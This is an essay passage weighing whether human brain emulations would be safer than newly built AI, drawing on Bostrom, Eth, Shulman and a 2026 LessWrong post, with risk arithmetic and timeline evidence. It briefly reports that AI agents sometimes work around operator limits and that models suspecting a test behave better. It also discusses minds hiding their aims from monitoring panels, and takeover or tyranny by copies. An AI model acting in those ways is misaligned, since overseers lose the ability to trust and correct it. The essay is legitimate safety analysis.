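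Speed could cause trouble even if nobody altered the emulation. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* mentions the possibility of running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. At that speed, one day outside would last about 27 years for the emulation. The post assumes that competent operators would avoid this, which they could do by slowing the emulation down or giving it company at the same speed. But much of an emulation's economic value comes from its ability to work faster than a human.

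### Choosing whom to scan

Whoever makes the first emulation can choose its character by choosing which person to copy. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, expect emulations to become far more intelligent than humans and compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". For guidance, they look at how astronauts, Supreme Court justices and DNA donors are selected.

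They want volunteers aged between 21 and 65, the upper age limit for airline pilots. The ideal candidate is happy, compassionate and averse to conflict. Using a standard list of ten human values, they look for people who care more about benevolence and the welfare of everyone, and less about power and tradition. They rank social skill and a talent for finding new problems above spatial ability, because programmers could add spatial ability more easily. They would exclude people with violent convictions, significant brain injuries, dementia or any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

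The selection would have three stages. A worldwide advertising campaign would invite applications, each with a short essay. The remaining candidates would take personality tests, which Feygin and colleagues would make long and tedious to put off half-hearted applicants. The finalists would then live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could see what the finalists were really like and the finalists had time to change their minds.

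Choosing whom to scan through a competition is better than scanning whoever pays for the laboratory. *3. Uploading* concedes that history's autocrats may be a biased sample. One likely bias is that people who become autocrats usually wanted power, and a project could pick someone who never wanted it. But the prize in this competition is a form of immortality and perhaps enormous influence, which would attract the people the tests are meant to keep out. Living under observation might not expose them, because they would know that good behaviour could win them the place. Feygin and colleagues also give no evidence that their psychiatric exclusions would remove people likely to abuse power, and many people who have abused it had no diagnosis.

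Two of their criteria are hard to combine. They would prefer to start with a team of AI safety researchers, who would understand the danger and could deal with any member who misbehaved. But they would also exclude everyone involved in the project and their families, because these people might feel pressured to volunteer. In a small field, many of the best-qualified researchers would probably have worked on the project or know someone who had.

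Scanning several people is still the most useful suggestion. If the testers misjudge one person, the others may notice and object, as long as they differ enough from that person and have enough power to be heard.

### Would its values survive enhancement?

Even if we know what someone is like today, we may not know what they would be like after engineers made them much more intelligent. Bostrom thinks this limits the advantage of starting with a familiar kind of mind. A change that improved an emulation's concentration might also make it less patient with slower people. Nobody has experience of the larger changes that a superhuman emulation would need.

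*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* suggests that simulated humans start cautiously, working as ordinary researchers without modifying themselves, though the best could be copied and might think many times faster. Later, a single volunteer would become slightly smarter while the others monitored her. She might describe her ideal world in detail while connected to a lie detector "which actually works". Bostrom describes a similar arrangement in which a few emulations receive each improvement first. A panel of unimproved colleagues then decides whether it has corrupted those emulations before anyone else gets it.

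A panel of this kind would know what to look for, since its members would be judging someone who had recently been like them. Bostrom points out that its tests would have been proven only on ordinary minds, and that a mind clever enough to be dangerous could hide its aims while the panel was watching. Small changes could also add up. Each version might seem acceptable to the one before it, even if the last would have horrified the first volunteer. The lie detector would help with all of these problems, but nobody has one that is reliable enough.

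An emulation's values can drift even if it is never enhanced. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an emulation would diverge from the original person unless someone took countermeasures, and that it would have to keep studying her to know what she wanted. Biological people's values drift too, and their friends rarely consider this a danger. But an emulation running a hundred times faster than the original person could drift much further in the same time, because it would have a century of new experience for each year of hers.

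*3. Uploading* suggests forbidding most upgrades rather than leaving enhanced uploads to supervise each other. Alternatively, it would allow upgrades only for uploads that accept conditions such as losing their mental privacy or being supervised by a more intelligent AI. This assumes that somebody has already built an AI they can trust with that much power. The post accepts this, and treats human uploads as more dangerous than newly built AI.

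### Obedience to whom?

A host might try to make an emulation obedient rather than rely on its conscience. A commenter on *3. Uploading* thinks researchers with complete access to an emulated brain could edit, monitor and control it until it was better aligned than an unfamiliar artificial network. The commenter calls this dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake.

A host could do much of this without knowing how to edit a brain. Bostrom describes employers who choose naturally compliant people and save them in a carefully prepared state. Each copy wakes up rested and eager after what it remembers as a holiday and a rousing speech, works for a day, and is gone before it can become resentful. He also shows that supervising everyone closely would at most double the number of emulations. If one supervisor watches every two workers, one higher supervisor watches every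 two of those, and so on upwards, then 1,000 workers need about 500 supervisors, then 250, then 125 and so on, which add up to no more than 1,000. Bostrom compares the result to a North Korean labour camp, and suggests using volunteers who can withdraw at any time.

Whether or not it is permissible, such control would protect the host more than anyone else. An obedient emulation would help its owner rig an election, which one with an ordinary conscience might refuse to do. Emulations were supposed to be safe because they would care about people without being told to, and a host that edits or selects for obedience weakens that motive. Even Feygin and colleagues' preference for passive, conflict-averse candidates has this drawback, because such people would be less likely to seize power but also less likely to stand up to someone who had.

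Emulations and newly built AI can both be too obedient, so this problem doesn't show that emulations are less safe. But an emulation's good character protects the public only if the host can't easily remove that character.

### Many copies acting as one

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers what copies of a single mind might do together. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, somewhat as ants do for their colony.

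An emulation's readiness to be deleted would be worth a lot of money. A host could save the emulation when it was working best, start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. A copy afraid of deletion would try to escape, so the method works best with copies that don't mind being deleted.

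Some people might not mind being deleted, because they agree with Parfit and see a deleted hour as a lost memory. Others might accept it for a cause. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life. Copies might also grow more loyal to each other, since someone who cares equally about two future copies of herself has a reason to make them care about each other.

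If wages fall as low as Hanson expects, even a small advantage would let one family of emulations outbid the others for computers. Superorganisms could therefore become the majority even if very few people were willing to join one at first. A country that banned them might fall behind countries that allowed them.

Emulations appeal on safety grounds because every copy could have the same well-tested values. Researchers could put one saved mind through staged situations, inspect its software, and then use copies of it only for short periods, so that none had time to change. Shulman imagines a police force of such copies, with an officer for every resident. It could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but it could also enforce a permanent tyranny.

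Rival countries could use superorganisms to police a treaty. Each country would staff joint inspection teams with copies it trusted, and the teams would have access to everything. The inspectors could send only short public messages, to prevent secret codes, and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that they couldn't take home what they had learned. Each inspector could still report a violation. If this worked, countries could check on each other without giving away military secrets.

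Shulman's example of the danger is a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. People who care about their own survival would be deterred by a 90% chance of death. The threat of retaliation might not deter a superorganism, which might see the loss of 90% of its copies as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, since it could replace them once it had captured more hardware.

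The doubtful step in the argument is that emulations would be willing to be deleted. Shulman cites philosophers' answers about teletransportation in the 2009 survey, but he notes that the question was about a person's successor, not about copies running side by side. Someone can also accept deletion in principle and change their mind shortly before it happens. But the argument needs only a few people who remain willing.

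Copies with the same values would also have the same weaknesses. If a clever argument or a bribe corrupted one officer, it would probably work on the rest, and a review panel of copies would share the blind spots of the mind it was reviewing. Choosing the original would matter far more than appointing one judge or general does now. Shulman recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations, in the hope that any superorganisms they form will keep fairly human values.

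Newly built AI can form superorganisms more easily than emulations can. Developers already run many instances of the same model at once and shut them down when the work is finished, whereas with emulations they would first have to find a person whose copies would accept being shut down. Superorganisms are therefore a concern with both kinds of system, and they remove one reason an emulation might have been safer, which is its ordinary human attachment to its own life.

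### What present AI can and can't tell us

Newly built AI has the advantage that developers can and do test it in staged situations before release, and some of its later failures become public. By 2026 such models do most of what people ask, but agents built from them sometimes work around limits that their operators set. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would. An emulation could suspect the same thing, and it would know from its original's life how people behave when they are being watched.

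Present models are also less alien than the paperclip maximizer. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can explain why cruelty is wrong and usually talk as if they agree. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* accepts that this makes them somewhat human-like, but argues that the resemblance fades as developers add more reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and mathematics. On this view, the training controls the model's behavior without determining its goals. The post offers no measurements, and developers can also use training to encourage honesty and concern for others. Still, writing is a more reliable record of what people say about their values than of what makes them act. Suppose a woman takes some money, feels guilty and returns it. A model trained on her diary can describe her guilt without having the motives that made her return the money. A faithful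 emulation of her would have those motives, but also the ones that made her take it.

Nobody has measured whether an emulated human would behave more safely than newly built AI, because no human emulation exists to test. Fly models can't show how often an emulated person would lie to its host or whether it would still keep its promises after a subjective century. The closest evidence comes from biological people who have held great power, but they all needed other people to carry out their orders and all eventually died, and an emulation might not have either limit.

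## Would trying to build emulations first reduce the danger from AI?

Even if a faithful emulation of a decent person would be safer than a newly built AI, that alone isn't enough reason to try to build one first. The attempt might fail but produce discoveries that AI companies can use, or it might succeed and somebody might still build a dangerous AI a few years later. "Danger" here means the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines.

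### Three routes to human-level AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three ways to build a machine as intelligent as a person. Programmers could design an AI from scratch, make a brain-inspired AI that borrows some principles from the brain without reproducing any individual's brain, or emulate a particular human being.

Eth plots the expected safety of each kind of system against its similarity to the human brain and gets a J-shaped curve. Newly built AI is at the left and is moderately safe. Safety falls at first as designs become more brain-like, because brains are messy and it is harder to give a messy system the values its makers choose. Safety rises again only near the right end, where the system is so similar to a real person that it inherits compassion and other human values. Brain-inspired AI is at the bottom of the curve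 because it is messy but doesn't inherit those values. The idea comes from Bostrom, and Eth adds that an emulation of a generic brain would fall somewhere between brain-inspired AI and an emulation of a real person.

The left side of this curve looks less convincing than it did in 2017. Eth imagined programmers trying to define fairness or happiness in terms a machine could follow. Today's language models learn what such words mean from text, and their inner workings are messy too. Newly built AI and brain-inspired AI may therefore be closer in safety than Eth assumed.

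Bostrom worries that people aiming for emulation, the safest kind of AI, could end up helping someone build the least safe kind, brain-inspired AI. This worry doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Both technologies need fast computers and a lot of neuroscience, but brain-inspired AI needs less neuroscience. Its engineers can work from general principles and fill gaps with their own algorithms, whereas an emulation needs nearly all the details. According to Eth, Bostrom concludes that it may be better to promote newly built AI even if emulations would be safer.

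Eth proposes concentrating on a technology that emulation needs and brain-inspired AI mostly doesn't. The best candidate is the nanoscale neural probe, a device that would sit inside a living brain and record the chemistry of individual synapses. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without such probes, because no existing method records that chemistry across a whole brain. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed instead to combine mass slicing with experiments on living neurons in the laboratory. Kording and colleagues' plan to infer the chemistry from labelled images is closer to the roadmap than to Eth's approach.

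Probes would also give brain-inspired AI an advantage over newly built AI, but Eth argues that this probably wouldn't change which of the two comes first. They would more likely arrive at quite different times, so a gain of a few years probably wouldn't let brain-inspired AI overtake newly built AI. Emulation and brain-inspired AI are so similar that they would probably arrive close together, and the same gain could change their order. This is reasonable, but if newly built AI is decades ahead of both, it will arrive first with or without probes.

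### Two dangerous arrivals

Bostrom also has a more general argument for letting newly built AI come first. The brain's architecture limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, and newly built AI has no such limit, so newly built AI will eventually be more powerful. If emulations come first, people have to survive their arrival and then the arrival of newly built AI. If newly built AI comes first and goes well, emulations can come later, when a powerful and friendly AI is already there to help.

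Some arithmetic shows how useful emulations would have to be to outweigh this. All the numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if newly built AI comes first, *e* the chance of catastrophe from the arrival of emulations, and *b* the chance of catastrophe from newly built AI that arrives after them. Building emulations first is safer only if

*e* + (1 − *e*)*b* < *a*.

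The (1 − *e*) is included because the later danger matters only if people get through the earlier one. If *a* is 20% and *e* is 5%, *b* must be below about 15.8% (0.15 divided by 0.95). Emulations would then have to make newly built AI more than a fifth less dangerous just to offset the risk they bring. If *e* were 15%, *b* would have to be below about 5.9%. If *e* were 20%, even perfectly safe AI afterwards would leave people no better off.

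Eth expects *e* to be low because the world already has billions of minds with human intelligence, and none has taken it over. The brain's tangled architecture would also make an emulation slow to improve, leaving time to stop a dangerous one. These arguments are more reassuring about a single emulation than about a million cooperating copies.

Eth also gives several reasons to expect *b* to be lower than *a*. People would prefer to upload someone more ethical than themselves rather than someone less ethical, so the early emulations might be unusually good as well as clever. They could work on AI safety much faster than biological researchers. At 1,000 times the speed of human thought, which Hanson considers typical, they would do nearly three years' work every day, so the rest of the world would lose little by waiting for them. They could also give far more feedback to an AI that learns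 human values by having people judge its behaviour.

However, emulations working to build more powerful AI would think just as fast. Eth concedes that a highly competitive economy of emulations, like the one Hanson describes, might tempt firms to skip safeguards, and that employers there would choose whom to copy based on profit rather than ethics. Hanson does expect typical emulations to be more careful, more law-abiding and better at coordinating than most people today. Eth argues that if a team of brilliant emulations couldn't build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it. That is true, but a less brilliant team that waits until its AI is safe may do better than a brilliant one racing a competitor.

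### The cost of a failed attempt

The arithmetic so far assumes that the attempt succeeds, meaning that emulations arrive early enough to help with newly built AI. An emulation that starts running a year too late counts as a failure.

Keep *a* at 20% and *e* at 5%, and suppose *b* is 10%. A successful attempt then leaves a total risk of 14.5%, an improvement of 5.5 percentage points. Suppose a failed attempt adds one point to the original 20%, because the research has helped AI companies to move faster. If *p* is the chance of success, trying is safer than not trying only if

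14.5*p* + 21(1 − *p*) < 20,

so *p* must be more than about 15.4%. The answer changes a lot with the harm that failure does:

| Risk added by a failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | more than 1.8% |
| 1 percentage point | more than 15.4% |
| 3 percentage points | more than 35.3% |

Someone who thinks emulation research helps AI companies a lot therefore needs to be fairly confident that it will succeed before supporting it, but a small chance of success can be enough if they think it hardly helps those companies.

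### Does emulation research speed up AI?

Some people who are afraid of AI would welcome a finished emulation but oppose most research towards one. They have argued on internet forums that nobody will build a whole emulation in one step. Researchers will first have accurate models of single neurons, then of patches of cortex, then of some of the rules by which brains learn. None of these partial emulations has to talk or think. But whatever makes human brains so capable must be somewhere among the parts, and AI companies are much better at turning a part into something useful than neuroscientists are at finishing an emulation.

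Critics argue that if a project's partial results are no use for building AI, the project is probably still a long way from emulating a human mind. If the results are useful, AI companies will use them. On this view, the research does harm until it is almost finished, and most projects will stall long before that. The critics cite Flourish, a company they say has $500 million and is looking for the brain's core algorithm.

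They also consider ways around the problem. A project could keep everything secret until the emulation runs, but that would take many years, staff would leave for other jobs, and even the news that a method works would help competitors. It could copy a brain without trying to understand it, but a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex. It could leave out the slow chemistry of learning, which AI developers would most like to have. The emulation might then behave like its original for a minute or so, but it couldn't learn anything or form a lasting memory, and one critic thinks it would be about as useful as a language model.

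Another shortcut is to use machine learning to fill in whatever the scan leaves out. If engineers train the missing parts to make the whole system perform well, they will get algorithms that work, but probably not the ones in the person's brain. The result would be brain-inspired AI rather than an emulation of her. It might think like her for thirty seconds and then become stranger as it learned in ways that no human does. Nobody can record most of a living human brain, so any project will have many gaps to fill, which makes this the critics' strongest point. It applies less to Kording and colleagues' proposal than to most, since they would train their software on measurements of real neurons rather than on the finished system's performance.

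Defenders of the research reply that it is too varied to judge as a whole. One suggestion is to improve brain scanning but not neuron models, because a better neuron model might improve AI by itself, whereas a scan can't be run as a mind without one. The objection is that scanning projects would produce huge amounts of data for decades before they produced a person, and AI developers could use that data to train networks to imitate brains, as they now train them to imitate text. That might work less well than it sounds, because evolution fitted the brain's wiring to biological neurons, which behave quite differently from artificial ones.

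A more specific defence of wiring maps is that they would add more to our knowledge of innate drives than to our knowledge of how the cortex learns. The cortex seems to use much the same learning machinery throughout, so small studies can already find out most of what a complete map would show about its learning. The parts of the brain that contain our innate drives consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories carefully describe only about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which the work will take centuries, and a whole-brain map would show researchers where to look first. Knowing how compassion works in people might help someone build a compassionate AI, and companies don't need that knowledge to make their systems more capable.

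This is a good argument for mapping brains to make newly built AI safer. But the same defender agrees with the critics that an organisation trying to build true human emulations would probably do harm.

It is hard to say how much harm emulation research would do by speeding up AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. This is only a rough guess, from an appendix that Anthropic's model Claude produced, as it did most of the post's appendices. It assumes that neuroscience will keep contributing as little to AI as it has so far. The critics agree that the contribution has been small, but say this is because emulation hasn't got very far. Both sides could be right, because $100 million would pay for a modest project and the critics are most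 afraid of one that nearly succeeds.

AI progress has probably made the spillover less important. Language models became very capable without reproducing any part of a brain, so a partial emulation would help AI companies less than it would have in 2017. It might still help them, since people learn from far less data than language models do.

### Why sooner might be safer

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulations each need most of a data centre, they will be few and expensive, and governments will have time to make rules for them. But if the software arrives after decades of hardware improvement, someone could start a million fast copies within weeks. Eth calls this a "hardware overhang" and worries about it for every kind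 of AI.

The LessWrong post estimates that computers are still scarce enough to prevent this. One emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors or their equivalent, mainly because it has to keep the state of every synapse in memory. The post puts the world's stock of AI processors at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations.

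Eckersley and Sandberg also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More scans would then be ready when the software first worked, so the initial population of emulations would be larger. That would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate the rest. This is another reason to favour scanning over neuron modelling, and it has nothing to do with AI companies.

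Eckersley and Sandberg consider computer security very important. If owners can stop others from using their computers without permission, an emulation can multiply only as fast as somebody pays for the processing time, and the technology is comparatively safe. If processing time is easy to steal, an emulation or a hostile government could fill other people's computers with copies, and they think emulation would then be more likely to destabilise relations between states. Thieves could also take the emulation itself. A project might spend years finding a trustworthy scientist to scan, and a rival could then steal the file and edit her.

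Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. Eckersley and Sandberg think that open methods and free software would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively expect security to be good enough, so they favour openness. Critics of emulation research would presumably oppose openness even if every computer were secure, because AI companies could still read the published results.

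### Could emulations still come first?

The boldest recent statement of the plan is *Upload the Human*, apparently a draft homepage by Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly. It calls uploading "the only credible path to aligned superintelligence" and describes a digital human as "aligned by definition". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. If "aligned" means sharing the goals of the person who was scanned, the second claim is nearly true of any perfect emulation, but that would include an emulation of a dictator.

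Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* suggests a different plan, in which superintelligence exists anyway and emulation helps people live with it. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross seems to have a similar view. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) reports that he expects people to be moving their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, and that he presents the company as a bet on what comes after the AI transition. Some in the field give reasons other than AI for the work. The nonprofit Carboncopies Foundation, for example, asks donors to support emulation as one of the most important scientific challenges of our time.

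Wissner-Gross forecasts a far earlier date than the neuroscientists' median of 2125. That date would still be too late if newly built AI reaches human level in the next few years, as some of the evidence from November 2026 suggests it will.

Much of that evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, and what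 Cotra calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The speed-up is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when models from other companies were included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

METR also measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long human testers take to do them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities are still improving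 exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares the extrapolated task lengths, at an 80% success rate, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 33 is only about 20 months of progress. More importantly, Naam finds that the gap is growing, which means that AI is improving more slowly at real research than at METR's tasks.

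Even if Naam is right, newly built AI would have to arrive very late for emulations to come first. The surveyed neuroscientists' median answer gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. So even if newly built AI took nearly another fifty years, emulations would have only about a 10% chance of arriving first, less than the 15.4% needed in the illustrative calculation.

### Could AI speed up emulation?

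When the neuroscientists answered in 2024, they may not have allowed for much help from AI. AI could take over the proofreading of wiring maps, plan experiments and write better simulations. The LessWrong post therefore asks how long emulation would take if human-level AI already existed and research effort were no longer a constraint.

Its estimate is about six months if everything works at the first attempt and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but more probably over a year. Most of that time goes on physical work that thinking can't speed up much. Chemically preparing a brain takes at least several weeks. Imaging a human brain in one year would need about 16,000 microscopes and the labour of 1,000 to 2,000 people or equivalent robots. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that measured the wrong thing couldn't scan it again. Researchers would therefore want to practise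 on mice first and perhaps on monkeys.

The most uncertain step is working out how neurons change over hours and days. Researchers can't watch a synapse change in an intact brain, because the methods that show enough detail can be used only once on the same tissue. They would have to grow neurons in dishes for one to three months, stimulate them, and then destroy them to see what had changed. The post estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

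Small errors in these rules could matter a great deal. Antidepressants and lost sleep change how people feel and learn, and an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might resemble someone on a drug. According to the post, an uploaded person could well turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane". To rule that out, researchers would have to observe emulations over long periods and judge whether they still seemed like their originals. METR found AI weakest at this kind of slow, open-ended work.

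The emulations might also be of little use as AI safety researchers. The post estimates that one would cost about $40,000 an hour to run and could reach at most five times human speed. An hour of its thinking would therefore cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. Eth's hopes for safer AI depend partly on emulations that think hundreds or thousands of times faster than we do. The cost could fall a lot, since one well-known estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities is hundreds of times lower than the post's figure for simulating its biology. But a cheaper emulation would leave out more of the biology, so it would be harder to be sure it was still the same person.

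An AI able to do all the work of building emulations would already be the AI that emulations were meant to precede, so relying on it would not get us emulations first. Weaker AI could still help. For example, it is already good at tracing neurons, which helps to map the brain, but mapping is not the hardest part of building an emulation.

### What a pause would change

The plan is more likely to work if governments pause the development of more powerful AI for long enough to build emulations. If the pause began when AI could already do most of the neuroscience but was still controllable, a few years might be enough. Everyone able to build better AI would have to stop, even though improving AI would be easier and more profitable than scanning brains. The pause would also have to cover brain-inspired AI, or companies could use partial emulations to get around it. No such pause was in force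 in December 2026.

The LessWrong post calculates whether it is worth spending money on emulation now to prepare for a pause. Its author guesses that $100 million spent today would shorten the later work by only about 0.3 months, because advanced AI would redo most of today's work anyway. If the later work takes 12 months, the earlier spending makes a difference only if the pause collapses during the 0.3 months saved. Assuming the chance of collapse is the same each month while the pause lasts, this is most likely if such pauses last 12 months on average, and even then the chance is only 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The author also estimates a roughly 1% chance that the world has such a pause and would benefit from emulations.

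These inputs are guesses, and one of them depends heavily on when the pause begins. If governments stopped AI development soon, before AI could do the neuroscience, AI wouldn't later redo today's research, so the money would save much more than 0.3 months. But emulation would then probably take decades, and the pause would have to last that long.

Researchers could also use a pause to work directly on making newly built AI safe. In the illustrative figures, building emulations first reduced the total risk from 20% to 14.5%. If the same years of safety research could reduce the risk from newly built AI to 14%, skipping the emulations would be slightly safer.
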